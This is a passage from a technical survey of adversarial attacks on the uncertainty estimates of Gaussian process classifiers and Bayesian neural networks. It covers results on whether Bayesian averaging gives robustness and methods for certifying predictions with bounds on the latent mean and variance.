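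They tested the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed the perturbations on ten ResNet50 networks and used them to attack another ResNet50 that they could only query for labels. With changes of up to 0.005 per pixel, or about one brightness level, accuracy stayed at 76%. The error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection thresholds, rose from 7% to 44%. Rejecting predictions at random would have given 24%. The attack transferred less well to a different architecture, EfficientNet, where the average error rate rose from 7% to 19%. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet, almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

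The attack needs the true labels, which an attacker may not have, but Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers can achieve their aims without them. Someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal. Against a two-class GP classifier, the equivalent attack would move the latent mean away from zero for approvals and towards zero, without crossing it, for refusals.

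Researchers disagree about which models resist such attacks best. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, held up better than a single network, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* ranks ensembles as the least robust of the methods it tested. Its most effective attack raises the probability of whichever class the model already favours. On CIFAR-10, attacks limited to changes of eight brightness levels reduced an ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, but reduced the variance of a network trained with dropout only to about 10⁻⁴. These raw values are a poor guide to detection, since a defender can set a different threshold for each model. But dropout also did better at ranking unfamiliar images as more uncertain than familiar ones, so the choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement.

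Arce and colleagues attacked the entropy of a small BNN trained on MNIST digits, trying to make digits look unfamiliar and letters look familiar. An l2 perturbation of 0.5, half the size of the change that turns one black pixel white, nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two groups. Raising entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters. This makes sense because an attacker can raise entropy by moving an image to the nearest decision boundary, but to lower it must find a region where one class dominates.

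Their method can also target a whole predictive distribution. The gradient then contains a ratio of two averages over the network's weights, and estimating both from samples gives a biased estimate. They remove the bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes. In a wine-rating example, the attacker aimed for twice the predicted quality and four times the variance. A perturbation of length 0.7 raised the predicted chance that the wine would score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%.

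Raising the variance was harder in Bayesian linear regression, which is equivalent to a GP with a linear kernel. Even with only ten training points, a perturbation of length 1 could not quadruple the predictive variance at an input among the training data. Much of that variance was measurement noise, which does not depend on the input.

### Training models to resist

Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, and Zeng and colleagues could still make adversarially trained models confident about unfamiliar images. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identified only one earlier work that proposed defences against attacks on uncertainty. One of those defences trains the network on examples that make its confidence as misleading as possible.

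*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports a more encouraging result. A prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities and is trained to behave in specified ways on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An attack designed to change the label but not the uncertainty lowered the detection score by only about 10 percentage points, and only after many iterations. The paper attributes this to the training, which it says leaves few perturbations that achieve both aims. However, Feng and colleagues cite later attacks that broke the detection of unfamiliar inputs in related models.

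Sournac and colleagues define the aim of their evidence-based training more precisely, as minimising the error rate among attacked inputs that the model accepts while having it still accept a set share of all attacked inputs. This measure penalises confident errors, but a model can't improve its score by rejecting everything.

### Testing against an adaptive attacker

The HCLU attack and PGD+ show why a defender should test an uncertainty-based detector with attacks designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner recommend using strong iterative attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector, and testing on datasets besides MNIST. They also recommend reporting false alarms along with detections, since a detector that rejects most attacks may also reject many benign inputs.

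Even an adaptive attack can fail because of how it is set up. The dropout detector would have looked fairly robust if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt to evade it. For models with randomized predictions, Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions before computing the attacker's loss, because averaging the losses usually gives a weaker attack. They also recommend checking for vanishing gradients, which are a particular risk with an RBF kernel far from the data.

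Another of their checks is to enlarge the perturbation budget until the model fails. If it does not fail, the attack may be getting stuck. DUE's results on house numbers fit this pattern. An HCLU-style attack that starts from several random points and limits the latent variance directly could test whether DUE is robust or the earlier attack was too weak.

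## Whether Bayesian averaging removes adversarial examples

The Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) in the previous section only approximated the distribution over their weights, often crudely, and this approximation may be why the attacks succeeded. A model that averaged over every function consistent with its training data would be uncertain wherever those functions disagree. Two theoretical results suggest that such a model could resist attack, but both depend on conditions that real classifiers may not meet.

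### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count only confident errors as adversarial. One kind is an input far from the training data that the model still classifies confidently. The other is a perturbation that takes the model from one confident label to a different one. A prediction is confident if its probability exceeds 1 − ε, and they suggest ε = 0.1. They prove that an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples under two conditions:

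- Invariance: any change that leaves the true label alone also leaves the prediction alone. If a shifted 3 is still a 3, shifting it must not affect the output.
- Fast-rising uncertainty: the mutual information between the weights and the label exceeds a set level everywhere except close to the training data.

The proof starts from a model that gives the correct label of every training point a probability of 1. Invariance extends this to every shifted or otherwise transformed copy of those points, of which there may be infinitely many. Because the output is continuous, each of these points has a ball around it in which the correct class keeps a probability above 0.9. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.325, the entropy of a 10:90 split. Entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so no class can reach a probability of 0.9 there. Any class that the model gives a probability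 of 0.9 or more is therefore the correct one.

The uncertainty condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove such a model exists, and that a GP can fail the condition if its kernel makes its uncertainty rise too slowly.

### Whether an RBF classifier meets them

A finite GP classifier with an RBF kernel and a probit link fails both conditions as stated. Its latent mean is finite, so no training point gets a probability of exactly 1. In the two-point model, the training points get only 0.805. The requirement of exactly 1 could be relaxed to "above 0.9", but the others are harder to meet.

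With a prior variance of 1, the uncertainty is too low to meet the condition even infinitely far from the data. The class probability there is one half, with an entropy of 0.693. Since the latent value has a standard Gaussian distribution, the probabilities from individual functions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their average entropy is 0.5. The mutual information is therefore 0.193, below the required 0.325. The prior variance would have to be roughly 3 to reach that level. The classifier is still unconfident far from the data, so the condition is stricter than necessary for the conclusion.

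Near the data, the limit derived earlier is a more serious obstacle because the latent mean can change much faster than the latent standard deviation when opposite classes lie close together. The high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples in the previous section show that trained GP classifiers can make confident errors without any rise in variance.

An RBF kernel also lacks the invariances that images need, because it treats a shifted digit as a distant point. Gal and Smith explain that a model without the right invariances can avoid confident errors only by being unsure about many valid inputs. The 3-versus-8 classifier of Grosse and colleagues is an extreme case, with probabilities so close to one half that hardly any small perturbation of its test images could count as adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition. Yet it still misclassified more than a quarter of the test images after the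 GPJM attack.

### Digits with a known density

To test the theory, Gal and Smith needed images whose typicality they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder that describes each MNIST digit by two numbers, kept the 0s, 1s and 4s, and placed a small Gaussian bump at each digit's position. The sum of the bumps gave a known density, from which they sampled points and decoded them into 5,000 training images.

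They trained a BNN on these images with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Its mutual information was high where the density was low, as the theory requires. Attacks on an ordinary network moved images into regions of lower density, even when the images still looked like the originals. The table shows how often a momentum-based iterative attack changed the label.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Changed by attack (%) | Changed by random noise (%) | Entropy under attack |
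|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 0.47 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32 | 23 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 0.03 |

The attack did little better than noise against the HMC network, which also became less certain as the perturbation grew. However, the attack drew a new network from the HMC samples at each step and followed that network's gradient instead of the gradient of the average prediction. A stronger attack might have done better. The data were also much simpler than real images, with three classes and two underlying dimensions.

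### Gradients that cancel

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue from the attacker's gradient instead of the model's uncertainty. Their argument relies on the data manifold, the set of inputs that can occur in the data. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel values, so their manifold probably has far fewer dimensions than that space.

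Suppose a very wide network has trained on unlimited data and fits the labels perfectly everywhere on the data manifold. The loss is zero along the manifold, so its gradient can only point off it. Because the data do not determine how the network behaves in those directions, for every set of weights with a given off-manifold slope, another set fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the prior gives both equal weight, the slopes cancel and the average gradient gives an attack no direction to use.

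The argument has a gap, because opposite partners can exist without having the same weight in the average. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proves a version of it using GPs.

Stating the result in terms of the loss also makes it look stronger than it is. A smooth, non-negative loss is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero for each perfectly fitted network, with or without averaging. The useful claim is about the slope of the network's output, which the GP version covers.

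### From wide networks to Gaussian processes

A network with one hidden layer of n units becomes a GP as n grows if all its weights are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions and the variance of the output weights is proportional to 1/n. The output at any input is a sum of n independent contributions, one per unit, so it becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. The type of hidden unit determines the kernel, and Gal and Smith note that sine units lead to the RBF kernel. After training, the posterior of the wide network also converges to that of the GP.

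Bortolussi and colleagues use this link to prove their result for GPs and then extend it to infinitely wide BNNs. They assume the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane within the larger input space. The latent function's average slope perpendicular to the subspace is then zero everywhere on it. This holds for any number of training points, for both classification and regression, and for most common kernels.

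For the RBF kernel, the gradient formula given earlier makes the proof short. The slope of the latent mean in a direction u is

(1/ℓ²) Σ tᵢ ((xᵢ − x)·u) k(x, xᵢ)

If x and all the training points lie in the subspace and u is perpendicular to it, then every product (xᵢ − x)·u is zero, and so is the slope.

Pythagoras' theorem gives a stronger result for this kernel. Moving a distance s perpendicular to the subspace adds s² to every squared distance, which multiplies every kernel value by the same factor. With p the starting point in the subspace,

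m(p + su) = exp(−s²/2ℓ²) m(p)

v(p + su) = 1 − exp(−s²/ℓ²) (1 − v(p))

where the prior variance is 1. The latent mean shrinks but keeps its sign, so no perpendicular move can flip a two-class decision, however long it is and however the attacker found it. The latent variance rises, just as Grosse and colleagues had originally expected of adversarial examples.

This does not protect against moves within the subspace. In a planar version of the two-point model, the training points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). An attacker who starts at (0.5, 0) and moves up by 1 reduces the latent mean from 0.578 to 0.351 and raises the variance from 0.249 to 0.724, but the label stays the same. Moving left from the same starting point by slightly more than 0.5 flips the label.

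There may also be few protected directions. The digit classifiers in the high-confidence-low-uncertainty experiments had 750 training images of 784 pixels each. Those images span at most 749 dimensions, which guarantees only 35 protected directions. Real images probably lie on a curved surface, which can extend through many more dimensions than the surface itself has. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces if only nearby training points affect a prediction, but they do not prove this.

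Their experiment with finite-width networks shows the same contrast between directions. The training data lay on a line in the plane. For HMC networks in one setting, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 512 units reduced the average slope across the line from 0.056 to 0.013, while the slope along the line stayed at 1.20. For ordinary networks of the same widths, the slopes across the line were 0.43 and 0.12.

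### What a zero gradient leaves open

A zero gradient at an input does not rule out adversarial examples farther away. In the two-point model, the latent mean has zero gradient at its peak, x = 1.20, but moving the input 1.21 to the left still flips the label. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. both point out that a very small gradient is not safe either, because FGSM uses only the signs of its components.

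Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that does not need access to the gradient, and found it much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks. But ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the model at neighbouring points, so a nearly flat output could defeat it just as it could defeat a gradient-based attack. Moving the input towards a training point of another class, as Maeshima and Otsuka do, would be a more independent test.

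Gal and Smith attacked a dropout network without using gradients. They laid a grid over the autoencoder's two-dimensional latent space, measured the network's uncertainty at each grid point, and decoded the points furthest from the training data at which the network was still confident. The network classified the resulting meaningless images with a probability above 0.9 in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images. They attribute these gaps in the uncertainty to dropout's poor approximation, since the HMC network did not have them.

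### The adversarial spheres problem

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, compared several kinds of inference on a problem with a known answer. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class. The model applies logistic regression to the squared coordinates, so it can represent the correct boundary, which is also a sphere. Because its weights have a Gaussian prior, the model is also a GP classifier, with a kernel built from squared coordinates instead of the RBF kernel.

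They trained on 1,000 points and searched each sphere for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. The table gives the wrong-class probability at that point before and after they redrew the samples or retrained the ensemble. Confidence here means the average probability of the correct class on ordinary test points. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of sampling methods that includes HMC, and variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

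| Inference | Confidence on ordinary points | Worst-case probability of wrong class | With fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with shared prior mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

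The single best weights had an error rate below 0.001% on ordinary points but could be more than 99% confident in a wrong answer. MCMC removed the confident error, but its worst-case probability of 0.558 was still enough to flip the label. With fresh samples, that probability fell to 0.205. This suggests that the attack exploited the particular 1,000 samples, and that averaging over the full posterior might have resisted it at that point. The Laplace approximation avoided confident errors only by making uncertain predictions everywhere, a weakness Kuss and Rasmussen had already described.

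Even on this simple problem, the prior mattered as well as the accuracy of the inference. Changing the prior lowered the worst-case probability further, from 0.558 to 0.341, which is too low to flip the label. The new prior, used in the last row, gives the weights a shared unknown mean, which makes it easier for the model to learn a boundary that treats all directions alike. This builds in part of the symmetry that Gal and Smith's invariance condition requires.

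### Repeating the attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues reported that their BNNs withstood gradient attacks on MNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The HMC network was 96.0% accurate under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but random changes of the same size reduced its accuracy to 85.0%. This should have been a warning sign, because it means the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples within the same limit.

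Feng and colleagues found three causes in the code. Like Smith and Gal's code, it applied the softmax function twice, and very large outputs caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient for their average prediction. If one sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.99, averaging the losses puts 99 times as much weight on changing the first network's output, although the attack has already fooled that network. Attacking the average prediction weights the two equally.

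| Inference | FGSM, original (%) | PGD, original (%) | FGSM, corrected (%) | PGD, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 97.0 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Variational | 93.6 | 93.8 | 51.5 | 0.1 |

The corrected attacks could change each pixel by 0.3 instead of 0.1, so the larger budget explains some of the fall in accuracy. Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training their own networks and attacking both kinds with the same budget. On MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.3% to 0.6% and that of an ordinary network from 99.3% to 1.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 6.7% for the HMC network and 8.0% for the ordinary one. There was no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller budgets either.

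Bortolussi and colleagues report a large difference on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, where PGD left an HMC network 86.4% accurate and an ordinary network 33.4%. But their attack averages gradients over sampled networks, so it may have underestimated the HMC network's vulnerability. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) also found that BNNs were much more robust than an ordinary network, but its adversarial examples were built on a network without Bayesian weights, so it tested transfer rather than an attacker who knows the BNN.

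Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of the theorem, but not the theorem itself. Their results do not settle what exact inference would do. Their HMC network had about 100,000 weights, and they drew only 100 samples after discarding the first 100. They regard the robustness of larger HMC networks as an open question.

### When inference is exact

Bayesian linear regression, which is a GP with a linear kernel, needs no approximation because its posterior has an exact formula. Arce and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with two features, where the outcome was −1 times the first feature plus 2 times the second, plus noise. The slope of the average prediction is close to (−1, 2) everywhere, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can shift the prediction by about 1.1. Averaging over the posterior does not cancel this slope, because the data spread across the plane and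 determine the slope in every direction.

Exact inference also does not give the most robust posterior. The standard posterior describes what the data imply about the weights and does not account for an attacker. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual loss with the loss under the worst allowed perturbation and derives a different posterior from it. In its experiments, this posterior was consistently more robust than the standard Bayesian one.

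*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also trains against an attacker, using randomised attacks, sometimes a mix of several types, on variational BNNs. It tests the networks with PGD and with the PGD+ attack of Feng and colleagues, who had objected that earlier methods of training BNNs on attacked inputs no longer approximate the posterior for the original data. If they are right, any robustness those methods provide comes from training against attacks and does not support the claim that Bayesian averaging is enough.

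## Bounding the latent mean and variance over a region

For a particular trained classifier and perturbation region, a defender can compute bounds on the latent mean and variance that hold at every input in the region. Theorems about Bayesian averaging don't show how robust a particular classifier is, and an attack can't establish these bounds because a better attack might push the values further.

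Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, compute lower and upper bounds on both the latent mean and the latent variance over a region. They took the method for three of these four bounds from Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, and added the lower bound on the variance. Patanè and colleagues later extended the method to more kernels and proved that the bounds approach the exact values as the region shrinks. A further step turns the four bounds into bounds on the class probability.

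The region is a box, in which each feature has its own interval. A defender can cover a region of another shape with boxes and keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among them. The same steps work with the Laplace approximation or EP, and in a sparse GP the sums run over the inducing points instead of the training points.

In the earlier two-point model, with training points at −1 and +1, an attacker who starts at 0.5 and can move by up to 0.2 can reach any point in the box [0.3, 0.7]. Across this box, the latent mean rises steadily and the latent variance falls steadily, so their extremes are at the endpoints. The mean ranges from 0.366 to 0.747 and the variance from 0.156 to 0.341, which gives exact ranges for testing a bounding method. With many features, the locations of the extremes are not known in advance, so a method has to bound the mean and variance without them.

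### Limits on each kernel value separately

A simple approach is to find the range of each kernel value over the box and assume the worst combination. In the example, k(x, 1) lies between 0.783 and 0.956, and k(x, −1) between 0.236 and 0.430. The latent mean is 1.037 times the first minus the second, so it is at least

1.037 × (0.783 − 0.430) = 0.366

and at most 1.037 × (0.956 − 0.236) = 0.747. These limits are exact. The input 0.3 is the furthest in the box from the training point at +1 and the nearest to the one at −1, so the worst case for both kernel values occurs at the same input. The best case for both occurs at 0.7.

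Bounding each kernel value separately gives loose bounds on the latent mean when the kernel values rise and fall together. For example, the earlier pair of training points with opposite labels, a tenth of a length-scale apart, had weights of ±167. If the points are at −0.05 and +0.05, the latent mean over the box [0.3, 0.7] runs from 4.8 to 9.1, so the decision is +1 everywhere in the box. The separate ranges give bounds of −21.9 and 35.8. No input can reach the lower bound, because it combines one training point's kernel value at the input 0.7 with the other's at 0.3.

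### Two lines around the exponential

To avoid such impossible combinations, the method expresses every kernel value in terms of the same input x. Cardelli and colleagues generalised a technique that Jones, Schonlau and Welch had published in 1998 for the RBF kernel. It splits the kernel into an inner and an outer part. For the RBF kernel, the inner part is a scaled squared distance to training point i,

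uᵢ(x) = Σⱼ (x[j] − xᵢ[j])² / 2ℓ²

and the outer part is the exponential, so that k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−uᵢ(x)). The inner part depends on all the features, but it is a plain sum with one term per feature. The outer part is curved, but it depends on a single number.

Over the box, uᵢ has a lowest value u_lo and a highest value u_hi, which are easy to find one feature at a time. Between these, the method encloses the exponential between two straight lines. The function exp(−u) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. A chord, the line joining its values at u_lo and u_hi, therefore lies above it, and any tangent lies below it. The method uses the tangent at the midpoint u_mid:

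exp(−u_mid) × (1 + u_mid − u) ≤ exp(−u)

The table gives the lines for the two-point model on the box [0.3, 0.7].

| Training point | Range of u | Lower line (tangent) | Upper line (chord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.045 to 0.245 | 0.990 − 0.865u | 0.995 − 0.866u |
| −1 | 0.845 to 1.445 | 0.683 − 0.318u | 0.703 − 0.323u |

In the printed formulas of Patanè and colleagues, the tangent has the slope of the curve at the midpoint but passes through the curve's left end. For the training point at +1, that line has a height of 0.869 at the midpoint, where the exponential is only 0.865, so it isn't a lower bound. An implementation should use the line that touches the curve at the midpoint.

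### Adding up the training points

The latent mean is Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the sign of each weight tᵢ determines which line to use. For a lower limit on the mean, a training point with a positive weight needs its lower line, because a smaller kernel value lowers the mean. A training point with a negative weight needs its upper line. If cᵢ + dᵢu is the chosen line for point i, then everywhere in the box

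m(x) ≥ Σ tᵢcᵢ + Σ tᵢdᵢ uᵢ(x)

Each uᵢ is a sum of squares, so the second sum is quadratic in x. Collecting the terms for each feature gives

Σⱼ (A x[j]² − 2Bⱼ x[j] + Cⱼ) / 2ℓ²

where A = Σ tᵢdᵢ, Bⱼ = Σ tᵢdᵢ xᵢ[j] and Cⱼ = Σ tᵢdᵢ xᵢ[j]². However many training points there are, each feature ends up with a single parabola. No term mixes two features, and within a box each feature can move without regard to the others, so the minimum of the whole sum is the sum of the separate minima. To find each one, it is enough to compare the parabola's values at the two ends of the feature's interval and at its turning point, if that lies inside. A feature that the attacker can't change contributes a constant.

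In the two-point model, the tangent for +1 and the chord for −1 combine into

m(x) ≥ 0.018 + 1.232x − 0.281x²

This parabola opens downwards, so it is lowest at one end of the box. It equals 0.362 at 0.3 and 0.742 at 0.7, so the lower limit on the latent mean is 0.362. Swapping the lines and maximising gives an upper limit of 0.760. Both limits are slightly looser than the exact values of 0.366 and 0.747 that the separate ranges gave.

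For the two contradictory training points, the lines give much tighter limits than the separate ranges. They bound the latent mean between 4.2 and 10.0, close to the true range of 4.8 to 9.1, which is enough to prove that the label cannot change. The limits are tighter because the large positive and negative weights mostly cancel in the sum before the method looks for a minimum. With separate ranges, the method picks the worst value for each training point before adding them up. Both approaches give valid limits, so a defender can compute both and keep the tighter one.

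Patanè and colleagues define a function U that returns the maximum of a weighted sum of the inner parts, or an upper limit on that maximum. The minimum of a sum is minus the maximum of the negated sum, so the lower limit on the mean requires subtracting U evaluated at the negated coefficients. Adding U at the original coefficients instead would wrongly give a lower limit of 0.742 in the two-point model, where the latent mean is below 0.742 in almost all of the box.

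### An upper limit on the variance

With a prior variance of 1, the latent variance is

v(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ R k(x)

where k(x) is the list of kernel values and R is the inverse matrix (K + s²I)⁻¹, or its counterpart in a classification approximation. Finding the largest variance means finding the smallest value of the subtracted term. Separate ranges for the kernel values are too crude here even in the two-point model, where they only limit the variance to between 0.079 and 0.425.

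The subtracted term multiplies kernel values by each other, so the method can't add up linear bounds as it does for the mean. Instead, it treats the kernel values as new variables r₁, …, r_N and minimises rᵀRr. Because the matrix R is positive semi-definite, this expression is convex in r, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

The difficulty lies in the link between r and x. Requiring each rᵢ to equal exp(−uᵢ(x)) exactly would make the set of allowed values curved, and the problem could again have many local minima. The method replaces the exact link with straight-line constraints in two stages. Each rᵢ has to lie between the lower and upper lines for its training point:

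lower lineᵢ(uᵢ) ≤ rᵢ ≤ upper lineᵢ(uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a sum of squared differences, one for each feature, and each squared difference must lie between a tangent and a chord in x[j]. All the constraints are now linear and the objective is bowl-shaped, so this is a convex quadratic programme, a standard problem that existing software solves reliably.

Every input in the box satisfies these constraints, but so do some combinations of r and x that no input produces. Including these combinations can only lower the minimum of rᵀRr, and a lower minimum gives a higher limit on the variance, so the relaxation can make the limit too high but never too low.

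In the two-point model, the programme gives an upper bound of 0.353 when each kernel value must also stay within its own range, while the exact maximum is 0.341. The kernel values at the programme's solution are 0.783 and 0.409. The first is the true value at the input 0.3, but the true second value at that input is 0.430, and this mismatch accounts for the gap between the bound and the maximum.

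### A lower limit on the variance

The smallest variance requires the largest value of rᵀRr under the same constraints. Maximising this convex function is much harder than minimising it, because the maximum lies at a corner of the allowed set and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A local search may stop at one corner and miss a higher value at another. The problem is usually stated as minimising the concave function −rᵀRr. Blaas and colleagues note that this kind of problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

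A guarantee doesn't need the exact maximum, only a number that is certainly no smaller. Blaas and colleagues obtain one by adapting a method that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986. It starts by rotating the coordinates. The eigenvectors of R are perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by factors called eigenvalues. If r̂ᵢ is the component of r along eigenvector i and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, then

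rᵀRr = Σ λᵢ r̂ᵢ²

The products of different kernel values have disappeared, and each term depends on a single rotated variable.

The next step finds the lowest and highest values that each r̂ᵢ can take under the constraints. Because r̂ᵢ and the constraints are linear, each value can be found by solving a linear programme, which is easy, and N training points require 2N of them. Over the resulting range, the chord of each square is never below the square, so replacing every square with its chord gives a linear function that is never smaller than rᵀRr. One last linear programme maximises this function, and the lower limit on the variance is 1 minus that maximum.

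In the two-point model, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two kernel values. With a = k(x, 1) and b = k(x, −1), the variance formula given earlier,

v(x) = 1 − (a + b)²/2.471 − (a − b)²/1.929

is already in rotated form. Four linear programmes show that a + b lies between 1.176 and 1.235, and a − b between 0.353 and 0.720. The chords over these ranges are

(a + b)² ≤ 2.411(a + b) − 1.452

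(a − b)² ≤ 1.073(a − b) − 0.254

The solution to the fifth programme is a = 0.956 and b = 0.262, for which the two subtracted terms total at most 0.855. The variance is therefore at least 0.145, compared with an exact minimum of 0.156. Again, no input produces this combination of a and b, because a reaches 0.956 only at the input 0.7, where b is 0.236.

The table compares the results on the box [0.3, 0.7].

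| Quantity | Exact range | Separate kernel ranges | Lines and programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | 0.366 to 0.747 | 0.366 to 0.747 | 0.362 to 0.760 |
| Latent variance | 0.156 to 0.341 | 0.079 to 0.425 | 0.145 to 0.353 |

The lower limit on the mean is positive, which is enough to prove that the decision is +1 throughout the box. The variance limits are needed to determine the level of confidence in that decision.

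### Which kernels the method covers

Cardelli and colleagues required the maximum of a weighted sum of inner parts to be exactly computable. Patanè and colleagues need only an upper bound on this maximum, so their method works with more kernels. They require the inner part to be a smooth sum with one term per feature, and the outer part to be smooth and to switch between convex and concave a finite number of times.

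The rational quadratic and Matérn kernels, common alternatives to the RBF kernel for rougher functions, use the same squared distance as their inner part. Only the outer part changes, so the one-parabola-per-feature calculation still applies and is still exact. A periodic kernel has squared sines in its inner part. These don't combine into a single simple curve, so the method finds the maximum for each training point separately and adds the maxima, which gives a looser bound.

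When the outer part is concave, the chord is the lower line and the tangent is the upper one. If the outer part is concave on the left of the interval and convex on the right, Patanè and colleagues first find a lower line for each part. They then extend the right-hand line to the left end of the interval. If it is above the left-hand line there, they lower that end until the two meet, which tilts the line enough to keep it below the whole curve. Repeating this handles any finite number of switches between concave and convex.

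Kernels built from others are also covered. For a sum of two kernels, the lines for each can simply be added. For a product, suppose that over the box one kernel is never below L₁ and the other never below L₂. Then (k₁ − L₁)(k₂ − L₂) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

k₁k₂ ≥ L₁k₂ + L₂k₁ − L₁L₂

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two kernels, so the rule for sums applies. A similar inequality gives the upper limit.

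These rules extend the method to generalised spectral kernels, a family that can approximate any kernel as closely as desired. A certificate for an approximation would not automatically hold for the original classifier, because the approximation error could change the predicted class near the decision boundary. Training the classifier with the spectral kernel from the start would be safer. For kernels whose prior variance changes from input to input, Patanè and colleagues replace the constant in the variance formula with the largest or smallest prior variance over the box.

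Cardelli and colleagues also treat the kernel of an infinitely wide network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). The inner part of this kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. The method does not apply directly to hybrid networks of finite width, because their kernel compares learned features and the distance between features is not a sum over pixels. A defender would first have to bound each feature over the allowed images, and then apply the method to the resulting box in feature space.

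### How the limits tighten

Patanè and colleagues prove that the lines converge to the kernel as the box shrinks, and that the limits on the mean and variance then converge to the exact values, provided that the limits on the inner part do. For the RBF kernel, a short calculation shows how fast this happens. The exponential's second derivative is never greater than 1 in size, so neither line is ever further from it than one eighth of the squared width of the range of u. If wᵢ is that width for training point i, the limits on the latent mean are off by at most

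Σ |tᵢ| wᵢ² / 8

Halving the box roughly halves each width and so cuts the error to about a quarter. In the two-point model, the upper limit on the mean over [0.3, 0.7] is 0.0135 too high. Over [0.5, 0.7] it is 0.750, which is only 0.0035 too high.

The formula also shows that the limits are poor when the classifier has large weights, which multiply every error, or when the attacker can change many features, which widens the range of u. Suppose a digit image differs from a training image by 0.5 in 200 of its 784 pixels and matches it in the rest, and the length-scale is 3.2. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1, u ranges from 1.56 to 3.80 and the kernel value falls from 0.21 to 0.022. The lower line reaches −0.008 at the far end, although an RBF kernel is always positive. In the middle of the range, the upper line is at 0.116 and the exponential is at 0.068. Over hundreds of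 training images, these gaps can easily add up to more than the latent mean itself, and the limits then prove nothing unless the box is made smaller.

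## From bounds to a certificate by splitting the region

A defender certifies a prediction by converting bounds on the latent mean and variance into bounds on the class probability. If these are too loose to show whether the predicted class can change within the region, splitting the region into smaller boxes tightens them.

### What a certificate has to prove

Over a perturbation region, the probability of each class has a minimum and a maximum. Patanè and colleagues compute a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum, so the range between the bounds is certain to contain both. The classifier's decision is safe if the lower bound for the assigned class is above the upper bound for every other class.

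With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so it is enough that the assigned class's lowest probability exceeds one half. With more classes, requiring its lowest probability to exceed every other class's highest is stricter than necessary, because these extremes may occur at different inputs. Suppose the region held only two inputs, and three classes had probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 at one and 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 at the other. The first class is the most probable at both inputs, but its lowest probability, 0.36, is below the second class's highest, 0.38, so the test fails. Blaas and colleagues point out that the exact test is whether the assigned class is more probable than every other class at each input in the region.

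A certified range also works for thresholds other than one half. For the bank that blocks payments only above a fraud probability of 0.9, certifying a blocked payment means showing that no allowed change lowers the probability to 0.9 or below.

### The worst corner

Suppose the latent mean lies between m_lo and m_hi across the region, and the latent variance between v_lo and v_hi. These limits form a rectangle, and every input in the region maps to a point (m, v) inside it. With the probit link, the class probability at that point is Φ(m/√(1 + v)).

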